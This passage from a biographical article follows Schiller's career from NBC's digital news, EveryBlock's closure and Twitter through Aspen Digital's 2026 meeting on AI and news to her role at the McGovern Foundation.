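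Schiller argued in her defence that a portal sends a site many visitors who leave almost immediately. She preferred a smaller audience that came back, and said few people outside the industry cared about comScore's ranking.

Traffic held up at first. The site and its affiliates had nearly 50 million visitors in June 2012, and Digiday reported 52.3 million for NBC's digital news network in June 2013, though the two counts may not cover the same sites. MSN was still sending readers to NBC then, under an agreement that expired in the summer of 2014. Traffic then fell by more than half, according to a single unnamed source in a GeekWire report. GeekWire also reported that revenue had dropped because Microsoft no longer sold NBC's advertising. NBC then laid off digital news staff in New York and Seattle.

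If the source was right, the drop supports Schiller's view that many of these readers had no attachment to NBC. It also shows how much the site had relied on them. She left before the agreement ended, so her successors had to deal with the loss.

### EveryBlock and Stringwire

NBC also acquired EveryBlock, a neighbourhood news site, in the Microsoft deal. The programmer Adrian Holovaty had founded it in 2007 with a $1.1 million grant from the Knight Foundation, and msnbc.com had bought it in 2009. *RIP EveryBlock* (Holovaty, 2013) explains that users could look up crimes, building permits and restaurant inspections near their homes, read local articles and talk to their neighbours. Accounts differ on whether the site covered 16 or 19 American cities. Holovaty left in August 2012, expecting it to last a long time.

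Schiller closed the neighborhood news site EveryBlock on 7 February 2013. Nobody had warned its users, and those who visited that morning found a farewell message, with no archive and no way to download what they had posted. All ten employees lost their jobs. Schiller said she had told them earlier that week.

Schiller told Poynter (2013) that EveryBlock was "a wonderful scrappy business" but did not fit NBC's strategy and, like most neighbourhood news sites, was struggling to make money. HuffPost's *EveryBlock Shut Down* quoted her as telling the Chicago Tribune that EveryBlock's losses "were considerable", though she gave no figure. She also said NBC had looked at other options, but none was viable.

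Holovaty accepted that a large company might not want a neighbourhood news site, but he objected to the way NBC had closed it. He told Poynter that at least one potential buyer had been in touch with NBC but had never been invited to make an offer, and that many other companies had contacted him since the closure to say they would have been interested. He would have helped to find a buyer if NBC had asked. He also disputed Schiller's statement, in a GeekWire interview, that NBC was working with each employee to look for another job in the company.

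Four days after the closure, Schiller said that NBC had been talking to possible buyers beforehand and still was. She said Holovaty no longer worked there and did not know about all of these conversations. She or her team had contacted at least three of the employees about other work, but none had a new job yet. About the sudden shutdown, she said only that she had discussed it with senior EveryBlock staff and "that's what we decided was best."

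She never explained why users could not have had a few days' notice or a copy of their posts, and this remains the strongest criticism of her decision. The argument about a sale is less one-sided. Comcast's cable division later bought EveryBlock from NBCUniversal, according to Technical.ly, and reopened it in Chicago in January 2014, almost unchanged. Holovaty had been right that somebody would want the site, although the buyer was part of the same company. But Kirkland (2014) noted that a Comcast spokesman could not say how it would make a profit, which had been Schiller's objection. Comcast extended it to Philadelphia and other cities, ten in all by 2018. On 19 July that year EveryBlock closed for good and its address began to redirect to Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor told users in *Welcome EveryBlock members* that it did not have EveryBlock's public data or news feeds.

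In August 2013, six months after closing EveryBlock, NBC News bought Stringwire, a service that let newsrooms use Twitter to find people at the scene of a news event, ask them to film with their phones, and watch the video live. Phil Groman had developed it from his master's thesis at New York University and had tried it during Hurricane Sandy and the Kenyan elections. According to Comcast's *NBC News Acquires Citizen Journalism Start-Up Stringwire*, NBC hired him to run the product, and no other media organisation had yet used the technology to cover live events.

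Schiller said Stringwire was immediately useful to NBC's television and digital operations and had "great commercial potential" in the long run. It also suited her mixed view of social media, because it used a network of verified contributors. She had told Comcast that eyewitnesses could now report directly to the public, but that much of what circulated was unverified and wrong. NBC was still using Stringwire after she left. Ellis (2015), in *Instant live video comes to the Breaking News app*, reported that NBC's breaking-news app was showing several live events a day with footage from NBC and Stringwire.

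### Head of news at Twitter

Twitter announced Schiller's appointment as head of news on 24 October 2013, shortly before the company went public. NewscastStudio's *NBC News names new digital, editorial exec* (2013) reported that many of her duties at NBC went to Julian March, an executive from the British broadcaster ITV. She started at Twitter in January 2014.

As Twitter's head of news, Schiller's job was to act as a liaison with news organisations and get them to use Twitter more, according to BusinessTech's *Twitter news head calls it quits* (2014). She had no newsroom to run, because Twitter employed no reporters. Business Insider's *Twitter's Top Newsperson Just Quit Less Than A Year After Being Hired* (2014) described the job as making Twitter "indispensable to newsrooms and journalists". She was also supposed to advise Twitter on how to improve its service for journalists.

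Beaujon (2013) looked at Twitter's dealings with television for clues about Schiller's job there. Twitter already sold advertisements that ran before networks' video clips, and it was introducing a feature that let people record or watch a programme from a tweet about it. By one estimate, 60 per cent of the world's journalists were already on Twitter, and Beaujon suggested that Schiller might work more with their employers.

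The two executives who had persuaded her to join, chief operating officer Ali Rowghani and head of media Chloe Sladden, left in mid-2014. MediaPost's *Twitter Taps Stanton As Global Media Chief* reported that Katie Jacobs Stanton, who had run Twitter's international market development, took over Sladden's work. In July Stanton made Schiller global chair of news, which added to her job the strategy for partnerships with journalists around the world.

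Schiller left three months later, on 8 October. She wrote on Twitter that she was stepping down so that Stanton could "reorganize as she sees fit", and called her time there "a fascinating experience." Stanton told staff in a memo, which TheWrap published, that Twitter was merging its North American news team with the team that worked with governments and election campaigns. Adam Sharp, who led the government team, would run both and take over Schiller's global role.

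According to the memo, Schiller had "decided to step down" as part of this change. That may be accurate, but the merger combined two jobs into one, and Stanton gave it to Sharp. Neither the memo nor Schiller's messages mention an offer of another post. Her departure was one of many that year. The head of sports had recently left after less than a year, and BuzzFeed News noted that Twitter also had new heads of product and engineering.

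In the memo, Stanton credited Schiller with joint projects involving CNN, The New York Times, NBC News and other companies, and with a framework for working with newsrooms that Twitter's staff were using worldwide. Stanton also wrote that Schiller had overseen the commercial release of Dataminr, a service that searches tweets for breaking news. Stanton gave no figures to support these claims, and people writing farewell memos are usually generous with praise.

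The New York Times called it "oddly conflicted" for her successor, Sharp, to advise both officials trying to influence public opinion and the journalists trying to see past them (quoted in Poynter, 2014).

### Consulting and the Civil Foundation

After leaving Twitter, Schiller worked as an independent consultant to established media companies and start-ups, including Vocativ, an online news company that used data analysis to find stories. She also spent three years as executive editor-in-residence at Weber Shandwick, a public relations firm, according to the PR trade publication O'Dwyer's.

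She then led the Civil Foundation, the non-profit arm of the journalism start-up Civil. Civil used blockchain tokens, digital units recorded on a ledger that many computers share, to govern a network of newsrooms. The Online News Association, a group for digital journalists, calls Civil a "decentralized marketplace for sustainable journalism" in its biography of Schiller.

Under Schiller, the foundation gave grants to support financially sustainable journalism and helped to uphold Civil's ethics and standards. The work on standards mattered because Civil's decentralised network had no editor-in-chief to enforce the same rules in every newsroom. Schiller was still running the foundation in 2019, when the Aspen Institute hired her to start in early 2020.

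## Aspen Digital and the move to the McGovern Foundation, 2020 to 2026

On 9 December 2019 the Aspen Institute (2019) announced that Schiller would lead its combined media and technology programmes, after a national search. She started in January 2020, according to her Aspen Digital biography. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 1949, that runs policy programmes, seminars and public events.

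### Three programmes become one

The institute created the job by merging three programmes: Communications and Society, Cybersecurity and Technology, and the Center for Urban Innovation. Communications and Society ran regular roundtables on AI, telecommunications and the radio spectrum, while the urban centre worked on "smart cities". Schiller also took over the Aspen Cybersecurity Group, the Aspen Tech Policy Hub and the annual Aspen Cyber Summit. The combined programme became Aspen Digital.

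Schiller had already attended the Aspen Institute's Communications and Society roundtables and spoken at its Ideas Festival, and she sat on advisory bodies in journalism and information security. She said her recent work had been about how technology affected "the information needs of citizens", and that she would now also take on broader questions about cybersecurity, innovation and cities.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation credits Schiller with "founding" Aspen Digital. She was the first person to run the merged programme, but the institute made the decision to merge, and much of the work was already under way. The 2026 Cyber Summit, for example, was the eleventh, and the roundtables on AI also predate her.

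The programme later expanded well beyond media and security. By late 2026, Aspen Digital's team page listed separate leaders for cybersecurity, emerging technologies, a project on social trust, a competition on workplace innovation, and the Aspen Policy Academy.

### Meetings, reports and the money behind them

Aspen Digital brings together people from companies, government and non-profits to discuss a problem, then publishes what they say or recommend, but it cannot make rules. Sometimes it uses a standing group, such as the Commission on Information Disorder, which made its recommendations in 2021. More often it holds a meeting of a day or less.

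According to Aspen Digital's *2026 Agenda*, its public Cyber Summit in Washington in November 2026 had sessions on protecting the data centres and power supplies that AI depends on, on export controls, and on old industrial equipment that operators cannot easily update or switch off. Speakers included two members of the House committee on China and executives from General Motors and the computing company CoreWeave.

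Companies help pay for such events. The security firm CrowdStrike sponsored the summit's opening reception, and its chief privacy and policy officer spoke the next day on a panel about the electricity grid with a senior Department of Energy official. Such sponsorship is common at policy conferences, but it meant that a company selling security products was helping to fund a discussion of what the country should do about security.

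The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the Aspen Institute $1.25 million in its 2024 round "to enhance public understanding and policy discourse around AI", according to the foundation's *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI*. It gave the same amount for the same purpose in 2025. Both grants went to the institute as a whole, and the foundation's lists do not show how much Aspen Digital received.

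Part of Schiller's job was hiring people whom officials and companies would take seriously. In April 2026 Aspen Digital appointed Matt Altomare to lead its cybersecurity programmes (Aspen Digital, 2026). He had run threat-hunting operations at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and helped set up the government's Joint Ransomware Task Force. Before that he had advised the Pentagon on cyber policy and served as an Air Force intelligence officer. Schiller said his experience suited the programme's work on protecting critical infrastructure, on international norms in cyberspace, and on partnerships to make the country more resilient.

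She also returned to public broadcasting as a convener. At a November meeting in Washington on the long-term future of public media, Aspen Digital reported, she urged leaders from media, philanthropy and research to think beyond "institutional muscle memory". She described public media's highest calling as serving Americans' information needs "to preserve democracy". At the meeting she could question the purpose of the whole system, whereas at NPR she had had to defend one organisation and its member stations.

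### AI, elections and the news

The website for Aspen Digital's project on AI and elections carried a profile of Schiller and one of the McGovern Foundation's president, titled *Vilas S. Dhar*. Dhar had also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He and Schiller therefore had a working connection before she joined his foundation.

Her own statements on AI in 2026 were mostly about journalism. Aspen Digital's *AI & News* describes a programme that helps journalists report on new technology and brings news organisations and technology companies together to discuss how journalism can support itself. In July 2026 the programme held a one-day meeting of publishers, technology companies and foundations at the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's offices in Los Altos, California. Aspen Digital's *Platforms, Publishers & the Future of News*, published in August 2026, describes the meeting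 in detail and is a good example of how Schiller worked.

She opened by telling the participants that the current state of news and AI was unsustainable. Many of the companies were already negotiating in pairs, but the two industries had made no joint effort. She wanted them to find steps they could take together. She said people needed reliable information "to be thriving citizens wherever they are in the world", and that this mattered to the companies' businesses as well as to democracy.

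The participants then heard new survey results from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which had questioned nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries. Weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 per cent, and was close to 20 per cent among people aged 18 to 24. Trust in news averaged 37 per cent, the lowest the institute had recorded. Social media and video had become much larger sources of news than chatbots, which supports Tom Rubin of OpenAI's argument later in the day that publishers began losing their direct connection with readers long before AI.

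Schiller led the discussion in stages, asking first what was stopping the two industries from reaching a healthier balance, then what each needed from the other, and finally what a good arrangement would look like, even if nobody yet knew how to get there. Aspen Digital explained in its newsletter that the meeting used a modified Chatham House Rule, under which anyone could repeat what was said but could name the speaker only with permission. This let company employees speak frankly. One unnamed participant from the technology sector said that when companies decided what their engineers should work on, the quality of information was "not emerging as important enough".

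### What the publishers and technology companies wanted

Publishers said AI companies were taking most of the value of reporting they had not paid to produce. Kevin Delaney, editor in chief of The San Francisco Standard, argued that this would eventually hurt the AI companies too, because their systems work better with good reporting to draw on. This argument is weaker in negotiations because the harm comes later and falls on the whole industry, so any single AI company can keep using existing reporting and leave others to pay for more.

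Copyright gives publishers only limited help. Francesca Barber of Politico pointed out that it protects the way an article expresses facts, but not the facts. A newspaper might spend months establishing a fact that a chatbot can then state in different words. Sam Feist, the chief executive of C-SPAN, said the value of journalism lay in discovering facts.

When Schiller helped to end The New York Times's paywall, she was counting on search engines to send readers to its pages. A chatbot can use an open page to answer a reader's question, so the reader may never visit it. Schiller acknowledged at the meeting that users like a full and accurate answer drawn from many sources, even though it causes serious problems for the news organisations whose work it uses.

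The damage so far is uneven. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, told Aspen Digital in an interview for the same newsletter that his magazine was losing traffic from general search queries. The number of people subscribing after a search had not yet fallen, he said, but he expected it to eventually. A magazine with a loyal readership is better placed than a small local site, and Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press warned the meeting that small local sites might lack the money to negotiate licences or rebuild their products.

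The publishers' most practical request was for data. They do not know which questions chatbots answer with their reporting, or whether users then look for more. "We are operating in the dark here," said Kristin Heitmann, the chief revenue officer of the Associated Press. The technology companies wanted publishers to describe products they would like to build instead of asking for their old traffic back.

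Barber suggested letting people use their existing news subscriptions inside a chatbot, so they could go from a general answer to a publisher's full reporting. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen of The New York Times liked the idea but asked what a publisher would still control if the reader never left another company's product. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft doubted there was a broad market for paid news and thought specialised information for particular kinds of work might sell sooner.

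At the end, Schiller said that some of the technology companies had offered to work with publishers on research into users' needs, help define new products, look into what data they could share, and continue their local news projects. A participant from Anthropic had offered to help publishers learn about the company's research tools, including one for surveying users of its chatbot, Claude. Someone also proposed a smaller working group on data.

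Aspen Digital concluded that collaboration between the industries was now "both necessary and possible". The offers are weak evidence that it was possible. None involved payment, and the companies had agreed only to explore what data they might share. The newsletter was more cautious, listing the move from a "publisher wishlist" to a working arrangement as something still to watch for. The meeting apparently made the disagreement more precise, but a meeting like this has no way to hold anyone to an offer.

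Schiller also had a connection to one of the publishers, The Guardian. She was already a director of its owner, the Scott Trust, when Aspen hired her, and a later biography from MIT's Center for Constructive Communication still lists the post. The Guardian's managing director for the United States argued for more data sharing at the meeting. Schiller's directorship was public, and the other publishers wanted largely the same thing.

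### Leaving Aspen

Schiller left Aspen Digital between the July meeting and mid-November 2026. The August account of the meeting still lists her as executive director, but Konstanze Frischen opened the main day of the Cyber Summit, on 18 November, as acting executive director. According to the Aspen Institute, Frischen had joined as managing director in August 2023 after a career at Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs.

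These dates make it doubtful that Schiller had taken over at the McGovern Foundation by June 2026, unless she held both posts for a time. The foundation's undated team page lists her as chief executive and describes her earlier career but does not explain why she moved. Aspen Digital's published material shows no sign of a dispute or pressure to leave, such as she had faced at NPR.

### Chief executive alongside a president

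The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has a $1.5 billion endowment, according to its *About President Vilas S. Dhar*. Dhar remains president and is also one of the trustees, who oversee the foundation. Schiller is apparently not a trustee, since the team page does not call her one.

In many organisations the chief executive runs the daily business and the president has a narrower role, but the titles have no fixed meaning. Staff entries at the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation partly show how the work is divided there. Dhar has his own office, whose director manages external affairs, policy and partner relations. Another member of that office works on the foundation's strategy and "day to day activities", which might be expected to fall to the chief executive. One executive assistant serves both leaders. Vice presidents run finance and strategy, but their entries do not show which leader they report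 to.

Dhar has also continued to speak publicly for the foundation's field. In November 2026 he discussed how to fund AI for everyone's benefit on Brookings' podcast *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026). All this suggests he kept the policy and public side of the work, but it does not show what Schiller controls.

### What the foundation pays for

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made 149 grants worth $75.8 million in 2025, the last full year before Schiller arrived, according to its report *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*. The foundation wanted AI to strengthen public institutions and give communities more say over systems that affect them. It listed its main fields as climate resilience, human rights, journalism, crisis response, digital literacy and health equity. Its technical staff also advise other organisations on matters such as managing data and testing AI models.

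Most of the grants are for specific tools. Open Climate Fix received $900,000 to forecast renewable energy for India's electricity grids, and the health organisation Jhpiego received $700,000 to expand a system in Nigeria that estimates patients' HIV risk. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and groups that support them received more than 20 grants, together worth over $9 million, or about an eighth of the total. Journalism is the part of the foundation's work closest to Schiller's experience. The Associated Press's journalism fund received $400,000 to help journalists report on AI, and ProPublica received $150,000 for tools to manage tips and search investigative data.

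In the foundation's announcement, Schiller, then still at Aspen, said the grants would let newsrooms and local organisations use technology "on their own terms" and called them an investment in public trust. The same announcement listed the $1.25 million for the Aspen Institute, the largest single grant of the year. She was endorsing a funder that supported her employer, as grant recipients often do.

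Nothing connects the grants to her later appointment. But her move takes her from the grantee to the funder, and if the Aspen Institute applies again, the foundation will have to decide whether she, as chief executive, should recuse herself.
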